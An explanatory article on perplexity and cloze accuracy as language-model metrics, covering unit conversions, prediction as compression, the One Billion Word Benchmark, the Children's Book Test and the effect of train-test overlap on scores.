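# Perplexity and Cloze Tests of Language Models: One Billion Word, the Children's Book Test, LAMBADA, WikiText-103 and the Problem of Train-Test Overlap

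## What perplexity and cloze accuracy measure

Perplexity and cloze accuracy are two scores for how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that reads some text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Perplexity summarizes those probabilities over a long stretch of text as a single number, and lower is better. Cloze accuracy is the share of passages in which a model correctly supplies a word removed from the text. Before researchers judged language models on exams and programming tasks, they judged them largely on scores like these. The One Billion Word Benchmark and WikiText-103 use perplexity, while the Children's Book Test and LAMBADA use missing words. Perplexity still has advocates, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers.

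### Predicting the next token

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, including "chocolate", "dogs" and "to". These probabilities add up to 1. The tester records the probability of "chocolate", the word that actually came next, then adds it to the text and runs the model again to get probabilities for the following word. The model is scored on the probability it gave the correct word each time, so it doesn't have to choose a single answer.

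Strictly, the entries in the list are tokens, the units of text that a model predicts. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Most current models give common words a token of their own and break rare words into pieces, down to single letters if necessary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that a test text can then never contain a token that the model lacks. Pretraining turns an untrained network into a base model by having it make the same kind of prediction over an enormous body of text and adjusting it slightly after each batch to make the actual next tokens more probable.

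One could score a model by the probability it gives to the whole test text, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. But that product shrinks with every token, so a long text would always look worse than a short one. The usual remedy is to take logarithms and average:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model assigned to each actual token, given everything before it. Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the same for either base, as long as the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm.

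Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. Their average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. A model that gave equal probability to k options at every step would have a perplexity of k, so perplexity is something like the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. If the third token had received a probability of one in a million instead of 1/8, it would have contributed about 20 bits instead of 3, and the perplexity would have been about 75. A probability of zero on any token that occurs makes the perplexity infinite.

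Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Perplexity fell to 170 for the model that also used the previous word, and to 109 for the model that used the previous two. The terms "perplexity" and "language model" both entered the field through Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM, which needed a quick way to compare models without rerunning a whole recogniser.

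### Tokens, words and bytes

A perplexity figure means little without its unit. Imagine a text of 1,000 words that a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits into 1,300 tokens. On disk the text takes 5,500 bytes. (In the usual encoding, UTF-8, an unaccented letter, a space or a comma takes one byte.) The model's loss is 2.3 nats per token, so the whole text costs 1,300 × 2.3 = 2,990 nats, or about 4,314 bits. That total can go over any of the three counts:

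| Unit | Number in the text | Nats per unit | Bits per unit | Perplexity per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1,000 | 2.99 | 4.31 | about 20 |
| Token | 1,300 | 2.30 | 3.32 | about 10 |
| Byte | 5,500 | 0.54 | 0.78 | about 1.7 |

All three rows describe the same model's predictions. A reader who compared a perplexity of 10 per token in one paper with 20 per word in another would wrongly conclude that the first model was twice as good. Perplexity per word equals perplexity per token raised to the power of the number of tokens per word, here 1.3.

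Shannon made this kind of conversion in 1951. He estimated from word frequencies alone that English carries 11.82 bits per word, and divided by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. When he counted the space as a letter, the figure fell to 2.14.

Bits per byte is the modern version. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, a paper that presents an 825 GiB collection of English text for training and testing models, preferred it to perplexity and gave the formula:

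bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

They chose bytes over characters because what counts as one character in Unicode is ambiguous. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced 0.293 tokens per byte across their collection. The imaginary text above has only 0.236 tokens per byte, so its loss of 2.3 nats per token comes to 0.78 bits per byte. At 0.293 tokens per byte, the same loss would come to 0.97. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a validation set of 18,523 documents that includes text from WikiText-103.

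*Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), which compares two ways of building a tokenizer, shows how far per-token perplexity can mislead. The new method cut validation perplexity by 13.2 percent, from 312.8 to 271.5, but cut bits per character by only 1.0 percent. Two effects explain the whole difference. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 13 percent drop at this level corresponds to a drop of only about 2.5 percent in the loss. The new tokenizer also split the text into about 1.5 percent more tokens, which made each token slightly shorter and easier to predict.

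*Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects to comparing languages by bits per byte because different scripts need different numbers of bytes for the same content. A Russian letter takes two bytes, so a Russian translation spreads the same information over more bytes and tends to have fewer bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) raise a more basic complaint in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They took models that had learned nothing and gave every token in their vocabulary the same probability. Such a model needs log₂ V bits per token, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits, but the text needs fewer tokens. The two effects do not cancel, so the models get different scores depending on vocabulary size, and on English web text the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. They also prove that any metric that avoids this must give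 up another desirable property, such as giving the same predictions the same score.

For comparing trained models, this seems more a caution than a refutation. Bits per byte still correctly measures how many bits a tokenizer and a network together use to encode a text, but it doesn't separate their contributions.

Older tests had a further complication, because they fixed a list of words in advance and replaced every word outside it with an unknown-word symbol. Google's *README.perplexity_and_such* (2013), a set of instructions for scoring language models, works through the sentence "I like bench-marking" with a model whose list lacks the last word. The model then has four things to predict: "I", "like", the unknown-word symbol and the end of the sentence. Perplexity averages over those four. (The terms are a muddle. Google calls this an open vocabulary, because the model can run into unlisted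 words, while other writers call any fixed word list closed.)

The unknown-word symbol makes the test easier because it stands for every rare word at once. A model that had to predict "bench-marking" itself might give it a probability of 1 in 100,000, a loss of nearly 17 bits. The same model might give the symbol a probability of 1 in 50, a loss of under 6 bits. Shrinking the vocabulary lowers perplexity further. If the vocabulary were empty, every word would be unknown, and a model could reach a perplexity close to 1, the best possible score, without knowing any English. This is why Jurafsky and Martin allow comparisons of perplexity only between models with identical vocabularies. A modern model that builds rare words from pieces has to predict every piece, so its perplexity is not comparable with an older one computed with the symbol.

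### Prediction as compression

The bits in these formulas measure the storage space the text would need if one used the model to compress it. The argument goes back to Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and told them the right letter after each miss. The person got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash for every correct guess, leaving only the 40 missed letters. This reduced text loses no information, because an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses could use it to restore the original. The twin would keep their own guess wherever there is a dash and use the given letter everywhere else.

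Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes how a language model can compress text that an identical copy of the model can then decompress. A token to which the model assigns probability p needs −log₂ p bits, and arithmetic coding can encode a long text to within a couple of bits of the total. The 1,000-word text above, at 4,314 bits, would shrink from 5,500 bytes to about 540. Log-perplexity is the average length of this code per token, so training a model to lower it trains the model to compress text.

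Greene compressed a megabyte of news articles from 2026 using three open models that Alibaba had released the year before. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.02 bits per byte, while the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, needed 0.80 and the largest, Qwen3-14B, needed 0.60. Perplexity doesn't account for the size of the model, but the receiver needs a copy of it too. Even the smallest takes up 600 megabytes, and Greene estimates that one would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of such text before the total, including the model, was smaller than with zstd, another ordinary compressor.

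No model can reduce its expected loss to zero, because even a perfect predictor can't fully predict text. Jurafsky and Martin explain this with a race between eight horses. One horse wins half the time, the next a quarter, then an eighth and a sixteenth, and the last four each win one race in 64. Reporting each winner takes 3 bits if all eight horses are treated as equally likely to win, but only 2 bits on average with a code based on the exact odds. This minimum average is the entropy of the race. A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for errors in the model's probabilities, so it can approach the entropy but never fall below it.

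Nobody knows exactly where this floor lies for English. Shannon's guessing experiments put it at roughly one bit per letter when the reader can see up to 100 preceding letters, and he thought it might be lower still if the reader could see whole paragraphs or chapters. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used a model that predicted each word from the previous two to show that the floor is at most about 1.75 bits per character. They offered this figure as the first in a series of falling bounds and proposed a standard body of text for measuring progress. Matt Mahoney, who worked on text compression with neural networks, read Shannon's data as a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits and argued for a value under 1.0. Greene's 0.60 suggests that the floor for news prose is also below 1.0, though a 2026 article full of stock phrases and quotations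 differs from the biography Shannon used.

The floor also differs from text to text. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, much of it in invented words, the same Qwen3-14B scored 1.87 bits per byte. So a score on one text can't be used to predict a score on another. The varying floor also makes percentage falls in loss hard to interpret. A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 bits cuts the loss by a tenth, but if the floor is 0.8, it is half of the possible improvement.

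### The cloze test

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test in a 1953 article in *Journalism Quarterly* as a way to measure how readable a passage is. The tester deletes words from the passage, asks people to fill the gaps, and counts how many they get right. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the article, the name comes from "closure", the term in Gestalt psychology for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Taylor wanted the deletions to be mechanical. He contrasted this with the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which an examiner picks the words to delete to find out whether somebody knows a particular fact.

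Three years later, *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (Taylor, 1956) reported that the method also detected differences between readers in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge, and that it gauged the entropy of prose. Shannon's work similarly measured how much of a text a reader can restore from the rest. Tests for language models kept the gap but mostly stopped choosing the deleted words mechanically. The Children's Book Test and LAMBADA use words or passages selected with some care, which by Taylor's distinction puts both closer to sentence completion.

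Cloze accuracy leaves out much of what perplexity measures. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right word first, whether it gives that word a probability of 0.9 or 0.4, although the log loss is 0.15 bits in the first case and 1.3 in the second. If another word ranks first, the answer is wrong, however close the right one came. But perplexity averages over every word and punctuation mark in a text, including each comma and "the", while a cloze test can score only the few words that are hard to predict without understanding the passage. A model could improve a good deal on those words with little change in its perplexity.

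Cloze accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model chooses from a list of candidates or has to produce the word freely. Random guessing is right 10 percent of the time with ten candidates, but only 0.002 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The same prediction can also be right in one format and wrong in the other. Suppose the missing word is "kitchen", and the model gives it a probability of 0.03. The nine other candidates share 0.02, and the remaining 0.95 is spread over words that are not on the list, the most likely being "house" at 0.10. The model gets the multiple-choice question right because "kitchen" is more probable than any other candidate, but if it had to produce a word, it would answer "house" and be wrong.

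Schaeffer and Koyejo express this as a formula. The negative log probability of a correct answer, in bits, is the sum of three terms. The first is for naming any of the listed options, the second for picking the right one among them, and the third for spelling it in one particular way. The third term is zero when each option has a single spelling. For "kitchen", the total of 5.06 bits is 4.32 for naming any listed option plus 0.74 for picking the right one. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the second term.

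Accuracy can leave out a large part of a model's loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, Schaeffer and Koyejo scored an untrained model on the text of the correct answers. The loss averaged about 135 bits per answer, of which 95.5 bits reflected the low total probability the model gave to the listed options. When they moved to a much larger vocabulary, the loss rose by 27.8 bits per answer, while accuracy stayed at chance.

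### Text the model has already seen

Perplexity and cloze accuracy are meant to be measured on held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of training. Test text can easily get into the training data, because developers collect billions of web pages, and the test passages often come from the web too, or from books and articles that websites have copied. Train-test overlap is the presence of test text, or near copies of it, in the training data. A model that has stored a passage can continue it word for word, and will give each next token a probability close to 1. Greene's point about compression applies here: a program with the whole text written into its code could reproduce that text from almost no data, but could not do the same for any other text. Similarly, a model may fill in a character's name in a cloze question because the same sentence was in its training data, without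 using the clues in the passage.

Memorizing even a small part of the test set can distort a score. If the earlier model, with a loss of 2.3 nats per token, has memorized 5 percent of the test set and has almost no loss on that part, its average loss falls to about 2.19 and its perplexity from 10.0 to 8.9. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether this 11 percent improvement came from memorization or a better model.

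Jurafsky and Martin use the term data contamination for training on the test set. They also warn that a developer who keeps checking new versions against the same test will gradually tune the model to it, even if no test sentence enters the training data. Overlap alone does not prove that a score is inflated. A passage that occurred once among trillions of tokens may have had almost no effect on the model, and a news story that quotes two lines of a test article reveals only those two lines. The term "contamination" is more useful if reserved for overlap that could raise a score without any better modelling of language. A search of the training data can find overlap, but determining whether it raised the score requires a comparison, for instance between the model's results on passages it had seen and on those it had not.

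## The One Billion Word Benchmark: predicting shuffled news sentences

The One Billion Word Benchmark consists of about 30 million sentences from English news articles, shuffled and divided into fixed training and test sets. Researchers train a model on the training set and report its perplexity per word on the test set. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), most of them at Google, introduced the benchmark in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*.

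### Why Google wanted a shared test

Until then, researchers mostly chose their own test text and prepared it in their own way. Orr and Chelba (2014) complained about this in *A Billion Words*, Google's announcement of the benchmark. As a result, readers often couldn't compare perplexities from different papers.

Google also had a practical interest. On a phone keyboard, the input patterns for "Yankees" and "takes" look very similar, so a language model has to assign "Yankees" a much higher probability after "New York". When a keyboard or speech recognizer makes a mistake, engineers need to know which component caused it, so it helps to score the language model separately.

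The Penn Treebank, a popular shared test, had only about a million words of training text. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) argued that the main difficulty at that size is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training text. They added that many ideas that work on small collections don't improve results on larger ones. They hoped large public tests would do for language modelling what ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, had done for computer vision.

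Chelba and colleagues chose a billion words because that was enough for the results to matter in practice, but not so much that only a large company could run the test. For very slow methods, they suggested using only the first 10 million or 100 million words.

### From news crawl to test set

The text came from News Crawl, a collection of news articles that the organizers of a 2011 machine translation workshop, WMT, had put online. Chelba and colleagues standardized the punctuation, separated the words and removed duplicate sentences. Removing duplicates cut the collection from about 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion. The exact total is 829,250,940, counting a marker at the start and end of each sentence. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018), which later set a record on the benchmark, gives the total as 768 million words. At two markers per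 sentence, the difference implies about 30 million sentences, averaging 25 words each.

The vocabulary contains every word that occurs at least three times, and has 793,471 entries including the markers. The unknown-word symbol replaces every other word. Chelba and colleagues then put the sentences in random order, divided them into 100 parts and held one part back. They split that part into 50 smaller ones and used one of these, with 159,658 words, as the test set. They kept the other 49 for future experiments.

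The vocabulary here is so large that the symbol stands for only 0.28 percent of the test words, or about 450. If it saves about 11 bits each time, as in the "bench-marking" example, it lowers the average loss by only 0.03 bits per word and the perplexity by about 2 percent.

Google published the scripts as well as the data. The project's page, *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark*, also provides the log probability that each of the simpler baseline models assigned to every word in ten held-out sets. Researchers can use these values, instead of retraining the baselines, to check whether a new model adds anything to them.

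### What shuffling does to the test

The sentences in the WMT files were already in random order, so Chelba and colleagues did not choose to remove the context between them. They warned that the benchmark was not useful for testing models that carry information from one sentence to the next.

One sentence in the collection reads "Well, Dexter caught up with me." Nobody could guess "Dexter" from "Well," alone, although the preceding sentence of the article may have named him. "Up with me" is much easier to guess, because it depends only on what usually follows "caught". A model can do well on this benchmark if it has learned grammar, stock phrases, and which names and words tend to occur within about two dozen words of each other.

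Sentences generated by Jozefowicz and colleagues show what a model with a perplexity of about 26 can produce. One is "Check back for updates on this breaking news story." Another begins "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach", which reads like local news, but Hever Castle is in Kent, England, and Long Beach is in California.

In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested a version of the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Their model reads text in segments and carries its internal state over from one segment to the next. They chose One Billion Word for one experiment because earlier sentences could not help the model there. Perplexity still rose from 25.2 to 27.1 when they switched off the carry-over, because segments of fixed length often begin in the middle of a sentence, and the model could no longer use the earlier part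 of that sentence.

Shuffling before the split also puts sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. The WMT news articles used in *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) averaged 551 words, or about 22 sentences of 25 words. Since 99 percent of the sentences went into the training set, a test sentence from such an article would typically have about 20 others from the same article there. If a test sentence were "At least 101 people were killed in the blasts," the training set might contain the next sentence of the same report, with the name of the city, or another newspaper's account with the same number of dead.

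Removing duplicates doesn't prevent this, because it catches only exact repeats. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues showed in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that near-copies are common in language modelling data. OpenAI's researchers found in 2019 that many eight-word runs in this test set also occur in the benchmark's training set.

Lazaridou and colleagues cite the benchmark as an example of treating sentences as independent even though news is ordered in time. They measured part of the effect on WMT news from 2007 to 2019 by training two models on equal amounts of text and testing both on articles from 2018 and 2019. The first was trained only on text up to September 2017 and reached a perplexity of 22.45. The second, whose training text included other articles from the test years, reached 21.11. The first model's perplexity was about 6 percent higher, even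 though only 6.3 percent of the second model's training text came from the test years.

The effect on One Billion Word could well be larger, because a model may have been trained on most of the article that a test sentence comes from. This overlap helps every model trained on the benchmark, so it should distort the ranking less than the scores themselves, though it may still favour models with more capacity to memorize.

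### Scores from 67.6 to 21.8

Chelba and colleagues reported results for several types of model:

| Model | Test perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy 4-gram | 101.3 | 3 hours on 1 processor |
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 87.9 | 0.4 hours on 200 processors |
| Katz 5-gram | 79.9 | 2 hours on 100 processors |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | 3 hours on 100 processors |
| Recurrent network, 256 units | 58.3 | 60 hours on 24 processors |
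| Recurrent network, 1,024 units | 51.3 | 240 hours on 24 processors |
| Weighted combination | 43.8 | |

A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, using counts of how often each run of words occurred in training. Most possible runs of five words never occur there, so the model often falls back on shorter ones. Stupid Backoff multiplies the shorter run's frequency by a constant. Katz and Kneser-Ney smoothing take a more principled approach, setting aside some probability for unseen runs. Kneser-Ney also uses the number of different words that a given word follows. "Francisco" may be frequent, but it nearly always comes after "San", so Kneser-Ney gives it little probability after any other word.

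These models can be very large, so engineers usually prune them before use. Chelba and colleagues cut the two smoothed models from 1.1 billion runs of words to 15 million. Katz's perplexity rose from 79.9 to 127.5, while that of Kneser-Ney, the better model before pruning, rose from 67.6 to 243.2.

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates an internal state that summarizes what it has read. Chelba and colleagues paired theirs with a maximum entropy model, which learns a weight for each sequence of words instead of relying on counts. Their best single model had a perplexity about 24 percent lower than Kneser-Ney's, but it took ten days to train.

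The combination is a weighted average of the individual models' probabilities. The largest recurrent network got a weight of 0.61, Stupid Backoff got 0.20 despite its poor score, and Kneser-Ney got only 0.06. Averaging lowered perplexity by 35 percent compared with Kneser-Ney alone. Cross-entropy fell from 6.08 to 5.45 bits per word, or about 10 percent.

The next gain came from a method that needed less computation. Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba (2014), in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation*, let a count-based model use word sequences with gaps in them. To predict "dog" in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the model could use "brown", skip two words, and then use "over the lazy". It reached a perplexity of 52.9 after 24 hours of training, and 41.3 when combined with the recurrent network.

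Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered the best single-model score from 51.3 to 30.0 with an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps. The model built its representation of each input word from the word's spelling, and had about a twentieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the earlier recurrent network. Training took three weeks on 32 graphics processors. A combination of ten LSTMs and the skip-gram model reached 23.7. Transformers set the later records. Baevski and Auli scored 23.02 with a single model that gave frequent words larger representations than rare ones, and Dai and colleagues scored 21.8 in 2019. *H-Transformer-1D* (2021) reported an even lower perplexity with a model about a fifth the size of Dai and colleagues', but the two results are comparable only if both perplexities are per word.

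Many later scores are not perplexities per word. Interest in the benchmark has revived among researchers working on diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and fill in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. Gupta, Satwik and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one from scratch on One Billion Word and reported a perplexity of at most 22.88, against 25.49 for an established diffusion model. Their score is not directly comparable with Transformer-XL's 21.8, because they used a tokenizer that converts everything to lower case and splits rarer words into pieces. If it produced 1.1 tokens per word, 22.88 per token would be about 31 per word. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) nevertheless lists the smaller Transformer-XL's 23.5, a per-word figure, in the same column as scores from this tokenizer. Baevski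 and Auli had avoided the problem by multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces and reporting perplexity per word.

### Old news and harmful text

Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Cohere, argued in *No News is Good News* that the benchmark measures how well a model imitates news articles from 2011 or earlier rather than its language ability. This would put a model with more recent knowledge of the world at a disadvantage.

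To test this, they trained Transformers with 128 million parameters on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took 10-gigabyte samples from the 2013, 2016 and 2020 crawls and trained one model on each. The later the crawl, the higher the model's perplexity on One Billion Word.

The direction of this result is believable, but the cause is less certain. A 2020 crawl may differ from a 2013 one in its mix of websites as well as its date, and it still contains plenty of old pages. Lazaridou and colleagues had a cleaner design, since their two training sets came from the same source and were the same size. They tested in the opposite direction, with old models on new text. Their models got steadily worse as the test articles got newer, especially on proper nouns and numbers. Words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22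 for all words. A model with 60 percent more parameters had a lower perplexity overall, but got worse just as quickly. Dates clearly matter for news, but how much of the decline in the Cohere experiment is due to them remains open.

The second complaint concerns harmful text. An earlier paper from the same group, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), found words from a blocklist in 2.3 percent of the benchmark's evaluation examples. It also compared models trained on unfiltered text, on text without any blocklisted words, and on text from which a language model had helped remove harmful passages. The unfiltered models scored best on One Billion Word and the blocklist models worst. Removing harmful text from the training data may therefore worsen a model's score on the benchmark.

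This seems to be a real drawback, but it seems to give weaker support than Ngo and colleagues suggest for their claim that the benchmark encourages models that are better at generating toxic text. A news report may quote a slur to condemn it, and, as they acknowledge, shuffling the sentences makes this impossible to check. The blocklist also removes a lot of harmless text, which could explain much of the worse score. The more selective filter, which kept 96.3 percent of the data, did significantly better than the blocklist.

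Their worry about factual accuracy is harder to dismiss. The castle on Long Beach would barely worsen a model's score on this test, because every phrase in the sentence is plausible and no earlier sentence contradicts it.

Still, the benchmark's age matters little when researchers train and test on its own text. Both sides of the split then come from the same years, so a better model of that text gets a better score however old the news is. Ngo and colleagues accept this use, saying the benchmark can assess how well a model learns "a specific fixed distribution". But when a model has learned from other text, its score reflects both its general ability and how closely its training data resembled old, shuffled news. This was the case for GPT-2, which did badly on the benchmark in 2019.

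Lazaridou and colleagues prefer to test models on text written after the models' training ended, which also keeps the test out of the training data. But articles are longer in some months, which raises perplexity, so they couldn't simply compare a model's January score with its December score. They had to train a second model on recent news and measure the gap between the two each month. One Billion Word stays the same, so a small laboratory can train one model and compare it with results from 2013, provided it uses the same words and vocabulary.

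That is a good reason to keep using the benchmark to compare methods, and some recent work does. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) describes its One Billion Word experiment as a "controlled validation" of an idea about the order in which a model fills in words. *Dynamic Chunking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the benchmark zero-shot, on models that had not trained on it, and found that an ordinary left-to-right model beat three diffusion models. If all four learned from the same text, the age of the news affects them about equally and the comparison is still informative, but their perplexities aren't comparable to those of models trained on the benchmark.

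## The Children's Book Test: choosing a missing word from ten candidates

Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), at Facebook, introduced the Children's Book Test in *The Goldilocks Principle* to find out how well language models use what they have read earlier in a story. The model reads 20 consecutive sentences from a story, rather than one sentence at a time as in the One Billion Word Benchmark, and then chooses the missing word in the 21st from a list of ten. The score is cloze accuracy, the share of missing words the model chooses correctly.

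### How a question is made

Hill and colleagues took 108 children's books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and used 98 for training, five for validation (tuning a model's settings) and five for testing. They chose children's books for their clear narrative structure, which should make earlier sentences matter more.

Software labelled the words in each book, and the missing word is always a named entity (such as a person or place), a common noun, a verb or a preposition. The nine wrong candidates are random words of the same class from the passage. The test set has 2,500 questions for each of the four classes, with an average of 445 words of context. According to Hugging Face's documentation page, *Children's Book Test (CBT)*, the missing word is a preposition in half of the 669,343 training questions.

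Hill and colleagues illustrate the format with a passage from L. M. Montgomery's *Why Mr. Cropper Changed His Mind* (1902). Mr. Baxter warns Esther Maxwell, a new teacher, that Mr. Cropper opposed hiring her and that his sons will make trouble. The next day Mr. Cropper meets her on the road, drives her home and is charming. Esther feels relieved, and the question follows:

"She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little."

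The candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther, course, fingers, manner, objection, opinion, right and spite. The answer is Baxter, since the person who exaggerated must be the one who gave the warning. But the 20 sentences start partway through the warning, after Montgomery has named the speaker, so a reader has to infer who was talking from a later sentence, in which Mr. Baxter privately doubts that the boys will behave. Cropper appears four times in the 20 sentences, Esther three times and Baxter only once, so picking the most frequent name gives the wrong answer.

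### Frequent words and meaningful words

Hill and colleagues complained that perplexity gives more weight to frequent words, such as prepositions and articles, than to the rarer words that carry most of the meaning.

Suppose a 100-word passage contains 60 common function words and five names. A model that halves its perplexity on the names saves one bit on each, or 5 bits in total. Another model that saves a tenth of a bit on each function word saves 6 bits in total and gets the better score for the passage, even though the first model may be much better at keeping track of who is who.

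Recent work supports the distinction. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) found that perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives was substantially higher than overall perplexity in every condition. A training method that lowered perplexity on these words made predictions of function words slightly worse. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that predictions of nouns and adjectives improved the most when models could read more of the preceding text, at every length from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

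Words that are hard to predict have a high loss, so they already make up more of the average loss than their number suggests. But a single average doesn't show which words a model got better at. The Children's Book Test solves this by reporting a score for each word class, which seems to me the best feature of its design.

### What people and models scored

Hill and colleagues had 15 native English speakers answer a tenth of the test questions. Some saw only the sentence with the gap, and others saw the 20 sentences of context as well. The table gives these scores with a selection of the results for models, in percent:

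| | Named entities | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, sentence only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, with context | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| Most frequent candidate in context | 33.5 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| Word distance | 39.8 | 36.4 | 38.0 | 23.7 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 39.0 | 54.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| LSTM, sentence only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
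| LSTM, with context | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Window memory | 49.3 | 55.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Window memory, self-supervised | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

Context raised people's accuracy on named entities by almost 30 points, so the passages clearly contain useful information about the missing names. The LSTM gained only one point from the same passages, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on the sentence with the gap. Even a crude fix, adding a cache that makes words from the context more probable, helped the Kneser-Ney model do slightly better than the LSTM. The cache raised its score on names from 39.0 to 43.9 percent but lowered its score on prepositions by nine points.

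On prepositions, the LSTM beat people by about eight points when both had the context, and by almost 13 when neither did. Hill and colleagues suggest that more than one preposition is sometimes correct and that people prefer a less frequent one. Verbs can also have more than one plausible answer. A sample question on the Hugging Face page reads "They are very kind old ladies in their way," ___ the king, and the candidates include both "said" and "remarked". The answer is "said", so a model can get it right by picking the more common word. The people also had not read the 98 training books, as the researchers acknowledge, so they knew less about how children's authors write.

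The wider context raised people's accuracy by 11 points on verbs and 3 points on prepositions. Each human score is based on 250 answers, so the gain on verbs is too large to put down to chance, while the gain on prepositions could easily be chance. Hill and colleagues describe the wider context as unimportant for both kinds of word, but their figures support this only for prepositions.

### How the memory network finds a name

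The best model on names and nouns was a memory network, which stores pieces of the context separately and looks up the relevant ones. For each mention of a candidate, it stores a window of five words with the candidate in the middle. It then compares these windows with the five words around the gap and chooses the candidate whose windows match best overall.

The training data gives the right answer but doesn't mark which mention of it is useful. Self-supervision treats the mention whose window of text the network already scores highest as the useful one, and adjusts the network if a wrong candidate's window scores higher still. This raised accuracy on names from 49.3 to 66.6 percent without extra labelling. Without self-supervision, accuracy on names was 43.1 percent when the network stored single words, 49.3 percent with windows and 31.8 percent with whole sentences. The "Goldilocks" in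 the paper's title refers to this advantage of medium-sized pieces.

A network like this can do well without following the story. In Montgomery's passage, the words around the gap are "that Mr. ___ had exaggerated". The stored window "that Mr. Cropper would carry" looks like a good match but gives the wrong man. The only window for Baxter doesn't connect him with the warning. The score of 66.6 percent is therefore good evidence that the network uses the context, but much weaker evidence that it understands who did what.

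### What the ten candidates give away

The Cropper question is easier than it looks. The passage has only three names, so the other seven candidates are common nouns, none of which fits after "Mr." Esther doesn't fit either, which leaves Baxter and Cropper. A reader who has seen none of the context therefore has a 50 percent chance of being right.

Simple rules also beat random guessing by a wide margin. Choosing the candidate that occurs most often in the context gives the correct name 33.5 percent of the time. The word-distance rule aligns the gap with each mention of a candidate and scores the match by how close the other words of the sentence are to matching words in the passage. This rule involves no training on the books, yet it is correct for 39.8 percent of the names, only two points below the LSTM.

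Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested a stronger model after replacing either the passage or the question. With both intact, the model got 74.9 percent of the names right. It still got 50.6 percent when the passage was gibberish with the candidates in random places, and 40.8 percent when the passage was real but the question was random. The 50.6 percent score beats all but one of the models that Hill and colleagues tested on names. A score on named entities should therefore be compared with about 50 percent, rather than the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

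Kaushik and Lipton also concluded, less convincingly, that the last sentence of the context is enough for comparable accuracy. The model in that experiment got 22.6 percent of the names with the full passage and 22.8 percent with only the last sentence, so it was hardly using the passage even when it had all of it. On common nouns, its accuracy fell by almost seven points with only the last sentence. The last sentence before the Cropper question is "Esther felt relieved", which doesn't help to choose between Baxter and Cropper.

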